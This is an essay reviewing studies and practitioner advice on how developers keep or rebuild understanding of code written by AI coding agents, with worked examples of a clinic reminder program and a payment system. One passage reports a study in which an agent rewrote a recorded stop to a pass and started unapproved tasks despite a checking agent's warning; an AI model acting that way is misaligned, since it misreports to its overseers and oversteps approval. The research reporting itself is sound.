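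Tornhill's remaining objection is that people learn what a program needs by building it. He cites a rule from the software engineer Robert Glass that a problem 10% more complex needs a solution 100% more complex. He expects that if agents make all the resulting decisions, developers will permanently be in the position of someone deciphering an old system. He doesn't object to writing things down first, as long as the document is only a starting point.

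Agents could weaken this objection because they can now build three versions of a feature in an afternoon for a developer to try. The developer can quickly learn what the clinic's patients want this way, but learns much less about how the versions work. Trying several versions therefore supports Haldar's view only if agents can handle what the developer didn't learn.

### Understanding enough to take part

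In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Geoffrey Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, wants people to "understand to participate". A project goes through many rounds with an agent, and a person needs "a rich set of concepts" to think of what to do next. Litt thinks the usual reason for understanding code, to check it, is the wrong one, because it gets weaker every year as agents get better at checking their own work.

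For example, if the clinic's developer knows that the program checks upcoming appointments every hour, they might realise that the same check could find cancelled slots to offer to patients who want to be seen sooner. A developer who knows only that each patient gets one text is less likely to think of this.

A receptionist could easily have that idea too, without knowing anything about sweeps, and an agent could then estimate the work. Many good ideas about software come from its users. Litt's argument is more convincing for ideas about the design, such as using one mechanism for both reminders and cancelled slots. But Litt argues from experience and presents no measurements of whether people who know the code have better ideas.

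Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about AI, took up Litt's phrase the day after hearing the talk. In Willison's version, people should know the code well enough to keep contributing as they work with the model. How much they need to understand can differ between projects, and Willison's own habits have changed accordingly.

In May, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* to no longer reviewing every line that agents wrote, even for production software. Willison compares the agent to another team in a large company. A manager who uses that team's image-resizing service reads the instructions, tries it out, and looks at the code only when something goes wrong. But an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect and can't be held responsible. When the service fails, the manager can also call the team that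 built it, while someone who approved an agent's specification may have nobody to ask. Each success makes it more tempting to skip the next check, and Willison expects this could eventually lead to trusting an agent at the wrong moment.

Willison doesn't think people have to read every line. By August, Willison was describing the key skill as being able to instruct agents confidently and then verify the result with confidence, by whatever method works. In September, the standard was stricter for security fixes to Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data. Willison and a colleague spent almost a week on them. For most of the fixes, one person produced a test that exposed the problem and the other produced the repair, so that two people looked at each issue.

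### Large changes without line-by-line review

Some developers have already shipped code written by agents without reading all of it. In the largest example, Jarred Sumner had agents rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in a different programming language, which added over a million lines. He relied on a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks) and on agents that looked for faults in each other's work, as Willison reports. When the code was wrong, he corrected the process that generated it instead of the code, much as a developer edits source code and recompiles. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

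Bun's developers had an existing program to copy and tests that worked on both versions. Most people who approve a specification for a new feature have neither. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Joël Abenhaïm (2026) describes a change to a 717,725-line program, an AI coding agent that runs inside a code editor. No tests of the new behaviour existed. If a user closed a panel while a model was replying, the reply stopped. Abenhaïm wanted the reply to continue and to reappear, without missing or repeated text, when the user reopened the panel. Much of the code relied on the panel staying open.

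Nobody reviewed the new code. The agent checked documents and code against each other instead:

1. It wrote a specification, which Abenhaïm skimmed.
2. In 14 sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files the change would affect grew from 110 to 160.
3. It wrote the code, and a separate session fixed the errors that the compiler and the unit tests (tests of small parts) had found.
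4. In 17 more sessions, it compared the code with the final specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row had found nothing.

Abenhaïm did not run the program until then. It worked, and no bugs appeared in about thirty later sessions of use. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430.

When first asked for the code, the agent made no changes and replied that a half-finished version would break the program. Abenhaïm then had it work in three stages. The number of faults found didn't fall steadily. The fifth comparison of the code found two, but the eighth found 13 and the fifteenth found ten. One session that found few faults was therefore poor evidence that the code was right. Two such sessions may be better evidence, but the same model did all the checking and could miss the same fault every time.

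This is impressive evidence that an agent can make a difficult change without human code review, but weaker evidence that knowing the specification is enough. Abenhaïm didn't study the 55-page specification closely, but had built and maintained the whole program over some 4,000 saved changes. The original request warned about pauses in the reply, lost data and events in the wrong order. Someone who knew only what the panel should do might not have written that request. Abenhaïm's company also makes the agent, and the paper reports one task with no comparison.

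Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined a process with more human approval, in which the user had to approve each document before the next stage. They used Claude Code on nine pieces of work in seven projects. Four involved software, and the others were books, a research dossier and their own paper. A second agent checked the documents against lists of typical defects. After each group of tasks, the main agent compared the names, sizes and dates of the project's files with an earlier list to find changes that no task had declared. This comparison could show that an agent had changed the wrong file, but not whether its code was right.

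The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud. The rules required the agent to stop every time, but the check led to a stop in only four cases. In another case, the agent recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry remained, but the work continued.

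Approval also failed. The agent asked the authors whether to replace the original figures in a book chapter, treated their ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to a plan they had already approved. The checking agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes. The authors later had the figures restored.

In another part of the same book, an agent noted four times that the text never mentioned two of the figures. Nobody acted on these notes until the authors read the chapter themselves. Similarly, a warning about software could easily end up in a log that the approver never opens.

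On first review, the checking agent reported at least one defect serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. Common problems were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Abdo and Brom can't say how many of these defects were real. They designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. Their study is therefore useful as a catalogue of failures, but it can't show how often other teams would see them.

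### How much maintenance agents complete alone

The leverage Haldar describes is worthwhile only if agents can maintain what they build. James Shore, whom Willison quotes, estimates the cost of maintenance as roughly the amount of code multiplied by the cost of maintaining each part. A team that writes twice as much code has to halve the cost per part to keep its maintenance spending the same. If each part instead costs twice as much to maintain because the code is unfamiliar, the team spends four times as much.

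Some of the most recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed these shares of the tasks that researchers gave them, without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
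| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates roughly doubled or more than doubled in seven months. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. These were research tasks at an AI company, and maintaining a clinic's reminders is probably easier. But even with some of the best agents available, people at OpenAI had to step in or do without a result on more than half of the longer tasks.

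Those figures treat each task separately, but maintaining a program involves a series of changes that build on each other. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. They completed the change with all earlier tests passing in 33.6% of cases when they built on the developers' code, and 19.6% when they built on their own. The best combination of agent and model made all three changes correctly in only 24% of the sequences.

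Most of this gap came from faults that agents had left in their own code. Two-thirds of the later attempts on that code began with earlier tests failing, and agents almost never repaired those faults. When the earlier tests all passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code (56.6% and 54.3%).

This result partly supports the view that knowing the specification is enough. An approver who knows what the program should do, and has thorough tests, could send faulty work back before the agent builds on it. Nobody did that in the experiment, and the agents never saw the tests. The experiment also used two smaller models, so the best agents would probably succeed more often. But it measured how well agents could continue from agents' code, not whether a person could.

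Other studies suggest that agents damage behaviour that already worked. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on long-term software development and found them particularly weak at avoiding such damage. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that building on an agent's code often caused problems after a single earlier change. The usual measures of code quality didn't explain these problems well, and the clearest sign in the code was a subtle change in behaviour. An approver may recognise such a change once they see it, but they have to know where to look.

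These results describe agents up to late 2026, and the OpenAI figures are rising quickly. If agents reach 95%, developers will need to step in much less often. But the remaining 5% could still include the failures that matter most, so how much people need to know depends on what happens if nobody can step in.

### How much different kinds of work require

Willison has accepted simple personal tools that appeared to work, because a bug in them would hurt only their owner, but he considers it "grossly irresponsible" to build software for other people that way. It is useful to make further distinctions within software for other people. No experiment has established how much knowledge is enough, so the levels below are judgements based on what could go wrong.

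| Program | What somebody should know | What happens if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A script that renames one person's photos | What it should do, and where the backup is | The owner restores the photos |
| A prototype for showing to customers | The requirements, and what data it stores | The team loses a demonstration, provided the data isn't private |
| The clinic's reminders | Also the hourly sweep, its search window and the "done" mark, and how to notice that texts have stopped | Patients miss appointments, and the clinic may not find out for days |
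| The shop's card payments | Also the order of charging and recording, what happens after a crash, and what the program saves for waiting payments | Customers may pay twice, and restarting the program may charge them again |

For the photo script, knowing the specification is enough, and reading the code would probably waste time. The prototype is in a similar position to Haldar's start-up, where speed matters more than anything the developers might learn from the code. The script and the prototype are both easy to replace, and somebody will soon notice if either fails.

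A developer needs to know more about the reminder program, even though it is small, because its failures are easy to miss. They need to know that it keeps a mark for each appointment, since that mark can stop the program from sending a text message that the specification requires. They don't have to remember how it formats a phone number.

Somebody should read the code that moves money, including what it does when the card company doesn't respond or the program stops halfway. Tests can cover those cases, but a person has to know about them to ask for the tests. The colours and layout of the payment page could be left entirely to the agent. The right depth of review therefore varies within a single program, and a rule such as "review everything" or "review only the specification" would waste effort in some places and miss dangers in others.

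How well people need to understand the code can also change while the code stays the same. Suppose the clinic tries its reminders on ten patients, and a receptionist phones each of them anyway. Knowing the specification would be enough for that trial. Before the clinic switches the program on for everyone and the receptionist stops phoning, somebody needs to learn about the sweep and the "done" mark.

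## Ways to keep or rebuild understanding, and the evidence for them

For a program like the shop's card payments, somebody has to know more than what is in the specification, and people rarely learn it by approving documents. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed the ways practitioners try to build or regain that knowledge. Of their 76 sources, 58 are practitioners' articles and 11 come from companies or vendors. The review shows what people recommend but doesn't measure whether the advice works or count how often each recommendation appears. The researchers call for studies of the advice's effects, and so far there are very few.

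### Before building

As a quick precaution, developers can sketch the design they expect before seeing the agent's. Some practitioners in the review recommend working out an initial solution or expectation before asking an AI. For the payment program, half a page would be enough to cover what the program saves for each failed payment, when it reads the delays, what it does if the card company doesn't answer, and whether it records the attempt before or after charging the card. The developer then compares the sketch with the agent's plan and asks about every difference. Someone who expected one saved retry time but finds three in the plan learns of the choice between Design A and Design B before any code exists.

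It makes sense not to show the agent the sketch until the plan is ready, because an agent that has seen the sketch will probably follow it, leaving no differences to ask about. The exercise might take 15 minutes. A developer who can't fill half a page learns how much of the plan they would be taking on trust. Nobody seems to have tested this with coding agents, so the case for it rests mainly on the generation effect.

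The agent's interview can also cover how the program will work. Anthropic already suggests that Claude ask about implementation, and a developer using another tool can give the agent a list of topics. The choices that agents usually make alone (data layout, error handling, ordering, dependencies and duplication) would be good topics to start with. For each, the agent describes at least two options, and the developer types which one they want and why.

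In the closest study, by Kasibatla and colleagues, people had fewer mistaken ideas about their program's rules after answering yes-or-no design questions than after reviewing a plan, although nobody had to explain the code. Typing an answer should make it harder to agree without thinking, but it also takes longer, and a developer who faces thirty such questions will probably stop thinking about them. The questions are most worthwhile where a fault would be serious. One of the practitioners says people should keep especially strong ownership of logins, payments, data deletion and database changes.

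Another practitioner advises writing the specification "for the intent, not the implementation", which seems to exclude such answers. A team can follow that advice by putting the answers in a separate record of decisions, which also keeps the specification short and free of details that soon go out of date.

### During building

Many practitioners recommend asking the agent for small changes. One of them never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. In the payment program, the agent could first build the part that saves failed payments, then the retries, and finally the recovery after a crash. The developer would read and run each part before asking for the next.

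Splitting one agent run into three smaller changes loses some of the agent's speed, because the developer has to come back three times. The evidence that it improves understanding is suggestive at best. Students who accepted an agent's changes file by file understood their websites better, but they had started out knowing more. A proper test would randomly assign developers to small or large changes.

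Developers can also write the interfaces by hand and let the agent fill in the rest. An interface here means the name of each function, what it takes in and what it gives back. For the payment program, three lines would settle a good deal:

```
next_retry_time(payment, failed_at) -> one time
record_attempt(payment)             -> attempt
charge_card(attempt)                -> accepted, refused or no answer
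```

The program can't charge a card without an attempt, and only `record_attempt` produces one, so it has to record the attempt first. The "no answer" result makes the developer think about outages. Because the function returns a single time, Design B is the natural choice, although an agent could still call the function three times in advance and save the results.

Only someone who can already picture the program's structure can write these lines in a few minutes. The lines resemble the skeletons that Golatkar and colleagues gave to agents. The effect of those skeletons on people's understanding is untested.

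The little evidence available suggests that retyping an agent's code by hand doesn't improve understanding. In the Trio experiment, people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. One practitioner still recommends retyping, as a way to build a mental model "through muscle memory". Rewriting the code is more promising, because the developer has to decide what to write. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who rewrote AI code and made sure they understood it before using it. The paper concludes that this student never took on comprehension debt, but the only evidence is the student's own account.

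### Reviewing a finished change

Developers who change unfamiliar code without AI usually have to understand it first, or their change won't work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a control gate built into programming. This gate is missing when a developer reviews an agent's change that has already passed its tests. The reviewer may wrongly believe they understand the code, and nothing in the process will correct them.

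To write the line of the payment program that saves the next retry time, a developer has to work out where 12:06 comes from. If they get it wrong, they find out when the program retries at the wrong moment. A reviewer sees a line that saves a time, thinks it looks reasonable and moves on. Because the reviewer didn't predict what the time would be, running the program can't reveal that they misunderstood the line.

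Spinellis gives several reasons why reviewers overestimate what they know. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found when people judged how well they understood objects such as zips and locks. Another is that faults are harder to spot in model-written code because it looks plausible even when it is wrong. A third is automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much and check less for themselves. They accept wrong suggestions and miss problems the system failed to deal with, such as a missing test.

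This argument comes from general psychology and probably overstates both sides of the contrast. The old check often failed, since programmers who read only the part they had to change have long made edits that broke something elsewhere. People who understood AI-written code poorly also tended to know it, though a developer can know this and still approve the change.

Many reviewers may not read the code at all. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 11 students during two 20-minute sessions and measured their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. Each student used Cursor's coding agent in one session and GitHub Copilot's chat assistant in the other. One session was spent on the student's own project and the other on an unfamiliar web application. The researchers divided the sessions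 into cycles that ran from one prompt to the next, and noted what students looked at to check the AI's work.

| Cycles in which students read code | With the chat assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| On their own project | 73% | 29% |
| On the unfamiliar application | 62% | 34% |

Students tried the application instead of reading the code. They looked at the application in 83% of cycles with the agent, compared with 47% with the chat assistant. In the most common cycle with the agent, they went straight from the prompt to the running application without looking at the code or the agent's account of what it had done. On their own projects, students never asked the agent how the code worked, but they used about a quarter of their prompts to the chat assistant to ask this.

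The 73% and the 29% come from different students, because nobody used both tools on their own project. But comparing each student's two sessions also showed much less reading with the agent. This is partly because students had to apply the chat assistant's changes themselves, so they could hardly avoid the code. Schutz and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, and the evidence that reading more code improves understanding of it is weak. Their EEG results suggest that mental workload was, if anything, higher with the agent, but the headset was noisy and one combination of tool and project had usable signals from only three people.

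Reviewers could save effort by reading selectively. Latif and colleagues propose tools that show which parts of a change follow the team's written conventions and which are new, so that people can concentrate on the new parts. In the payment program, a reviewer might skim the database code, which looks like the team's other database code, and spend more time on the retry code.

A company can also require a second reviewer. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by describing what one wants to an AI, Amazon did this during a 90-day "code safety reset", when changes to around 335 critical systems went through two-person review and a formal documentation and approval step. A second review takes more staff time, and two people can still approve a change that neither could explain.

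### Explaining a change before merging it

Some practitioners want developers to explain each change, or pass a quiz on it, before they can merge it into the main version of a program. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describes an agent that quizzes developers and blocks the change until they can explain it. Reviewing code instead of writing it removes the need to understand it before it is merged, and such a check would partly restore that need.

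*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) is the one direct test of this idea. Seventy-eight novices had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third could insert an AI's code with one click, and a third used the same AI but had to explain its code before inserting it.

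A window prompted this last group to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handled state updates, meaning changes to the data the application keeps while it runs. Another model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and unlocked the code at 3, a score that required saying why the code worked and not just what it did. If the score was lower, the model gave the novice guiding questions, and the novice tried again.

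Afterwards, all participants had 30 minutes to repair a new fault in the application without the AI. When a student added a course, it appeared but vanished when the page reloaded, because the application no longer waited for the database to confirm the change.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to build | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
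| Average score for the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Participants who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Participants spent a median of 14 minutes in total explaining the code. They needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass each check, and in 62% of the rejected attempts they only repeated the prompt or the names in the code. At first, most of the group called the checks annoying or an obstacle.

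A difference of ten people out of 26 is large, but the checks were unusually well matched to the repair. The window repeatedly showed questions about state updates, and the fault was in a state update. One of the sample answers used to set the pass mark explained why the application waits for the database. A fault in another part of the program might have produced a much smaller difference. People who had to explain their code also spent longer working with it, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The participants were also novices, repairing code they had seen within the last two hours.

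Six of the people who used AI freely, without the checks, repaired the fault. They had asked the AI for explanations about four times each, while those who failed had hardly asked at all.

A check could also help before it takes place, since people may pay more attention if they know they will have to explain something. In one experiment in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed either the original or the copy, but never both. Some students could copy as many pictures as they liked after each look. Others had to look again for every picture, so they hardly needed their memory. Half of each group knew that a memory test would follow.

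| Pictures later put back in the right place, out of 12 | Didn't know about the test | Knew about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Copied as many as they liked per look | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Copied one per look | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Relying on the screen eliminated most of students' memory of the pictures, but this effect almost disappeared when they knew about the test. Remembering the pictures took effort, though. Students who copied one picture at a time spent about 45 seconds on each arrangement if they knew about the test and 35 if they didn't.

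A developer who expects questions about an agent's code might likewise slow down and study it. The students handled every picture, though, and a developer may never open the file they will have to explain. The AI group in the Trio experiment also expected a quiz and still did poorly, but the researchers had encouraged speed. An announced check may therefore help only if people get time to prepare.

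The form of the questions matters too. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024), one learner said that tracing the values of variables through AI-written code made them slow down and think. With a technique called "lead-and-reveal", another felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing", and several wanted hints after a wrong answer.

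### A five-question check for the payment program

The AI examiner at Bar-Ilan University is a useful model for such a check. Its questions cover design choices, unusual cases, error handling, the flow of the code and connections between files. Before each exercise, staff removed topics that students could address using only the instructions. A check for approvers should likewise leave out anything they could answer from the specification alone.

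Suppose the agent built Design B. The program records each attempt before it charges the card. If the card company doesn't answer, the program raises an alarm and doesn't count the attempt as one of the three retries.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A payment fails at 12:00 and every retry fails at once. When is the last retry if the shop changes the delays to 2, 10 and 60 minutes at 12:03? And if it changes them at 12:10? | 13:06 and 12:31. The program sets the last retry at 12:06, using the delays that apply at that moment. |
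| 2. The card company accepts a charge, but the program crashes before saving the result. What happens when it restarts? | It doesn't charge the card again, because it has already recorded the attempt. The payment still looks unpaid, so somebody has to check with the card company. |
| 3. The card company doesn't answer for an hour. What happens to waiting payments, and who finds out? | They keep their remaining retries. The developer can say who receives the alarm. |
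| 4. The shop wants a fourth retry. What would you change, and what could go wrong? | The delay settings, and every place in the code that assumes there are three. |
| 5. Why does the program save only the next retry time, and when would saving all three be better? | New delays can apply to payments that are already waiting. Saving all three suits a shop that tells customers when the last attempt will come. |

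The developer gets time to study the code, then answers the questions without looking at it or asking the agent. A colleague marks the answers against the code and, where possible, runs the first three cases with the stand-in for the card company. The pass mark is a judgement, but four out of five would be reasonable, with questions 2 and 3 both correct because mistakes there could cost customers money or hide an outage.

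If the developer fails, the change waits while they read the code behind the questions they got wrong and run those cases. The next day, they answer new versions of the questions with different times and delays. After a second failure, the team could ask the agent for a simpler design or smaller changes, or make someone else responsible for the code. A wrong answer may also reveal a problem with the program. If the developer expected the 12:10 change to affect the last retry, and the shop would expect that too, both the specification and the code need changing. If nobody can answer question 5, the team should decide whether to keep the design and record the reasons for its decision.

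The check would take each person about 15 minutes, plus preparation. That is too long for a colour change on the payment page, but reasonable for code that charges cards. After the check, a second person would also know how the retries work. An AI examiner would be cheaper, if its marks prove reliable. Sarne and colleagues paid at most $1.37 in model fees for each 16-minute examination. They also cite a course in which staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral examinations each.

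Managers shouldn't use comprehension scores to rate developers. Tavantzis and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from admitting what they don't understand, and recommend using the scores only for whole teams, to decide where they need to share knowledge.

### Rebuilding understanding later

Checks before merging don't help with code that has already been merged, and developers forget much of what they learned to pass them. One practitioner suggests a quarterly audit in which the team lists frequently changed files that AI largely wrote, then tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Others watch for repairs that take longer or changes the team has to undo. These signs are easier to track, but messy code or a difficult month could also produce them.

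In a walkthrough, a developer leads colleagues through the code by following one case, such as a payment that fails and then succeeds on its last retry. Anyone can interrupt to ask what would happen if something went differently. This takes up several people's time, but it quickly shows which parts of the code the developer can't explain. The Osaka course, where students explained their code every week, offers some support, but it had no comparison group without weekly questions.

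Teams can also schedule refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. In the payment program, a developer could replace two copies of the card-charging code with one. To do this safely, they have to find everything that uses either copy and predict how the change will affect it, as they would when adding a feature. Refactoring may introduce new faults, and it teaches the developer little if the agent does it, since they then have another finished change to review.

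Decision records preserve reasons that nobody can recover from the code. One practitioner recommends writing down what a change solves, why the team chose that approach, its known edge cases and the trade-offs. At the clinic, a record might read, "We run the sweep hourly because the hosting company allows scheduled jobs at most once an hour. We rejected a timer for each appointment because appointments move." Writing this takes a few minutes and could stop a newcomer from changing the schedule to every ten minutes, but the record helps only people who read it. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest testing whether access to such reasons helps people understand and change AI-generated software.

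Asking an agent to explain code is easier than any of these methods, but the evidence for it is mixed. Beginners in the repair experiment who asked for explanations did well, perhaps because they were more curious to begin with. In a more controlled comparison, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six Java programs of 30 to 70 lines, half of them with help from Google's chat assistant Gemini, then answered four questions about each program without AI. They scored highly either way, so the experiment gives no evidence that the explanations helped, although programs this short may have been too easy to show a benefit.

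While they read, the students also had to press a button whenever a small motor vibrated against their arm or shoulder. They reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help, a sign of higher mental workload, yet they didn't rate those tasks as more demanding. Some skimmed the code or read the explanation instead. Several AI tools now have learning modes meant to prevent this, but *Vibe Coding* found no evaluation of whether those modes close the gap in understanding. In other experiments, explaining things exposed people's ignorance, so it may be better for the developer to explain the code and the agent to look for mistakes in the explanation.

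A diagram could show developers how a program fits together without making them read all of it. For *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a coding tool with a live diagram next to the agent's chat. The diagram divides a program into at most eight parts by function, connects them with labelled arrows and highlights the parts the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers used an agent to add three features to a program that turns marked-up text into web pages, and only half of them had the diagram alongside the chat.

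| | With the diagram | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the features they had added, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points the group earned for relationships between parts | 37 | 27 |
| Points the group earned for exact locations in the code | 7 | 17 |
| Median extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The diagram made almost no difference to overall comprehension, but it may have changed what people understood. Those who had it knew more about how the parts worked together and less about where things were in the code. That could be a good trade, since it's easier to search for where something is than for how it works with other parts. They also kept up their pace on later tasks, while the others slowed down. However, the groups were tiny, the researchers hadn't planned to compare pace, and participants could look at the diagram while answering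 the questions.

The low scores in both groups are more striking than the difference between them. Everyone completed all three features and passed every test, yet the typical participant earned little more than a third of the points for explaining what they had just added. People in both groups had pasted the task descriptions straight into the agent, and all eight who had the diagram said they had accepted some changes without really checking them. Chou and colleagues think a tool can do little to improve understanding when the task doesn't require any, and would next use tasks that people can't hand to the agent in a single message.
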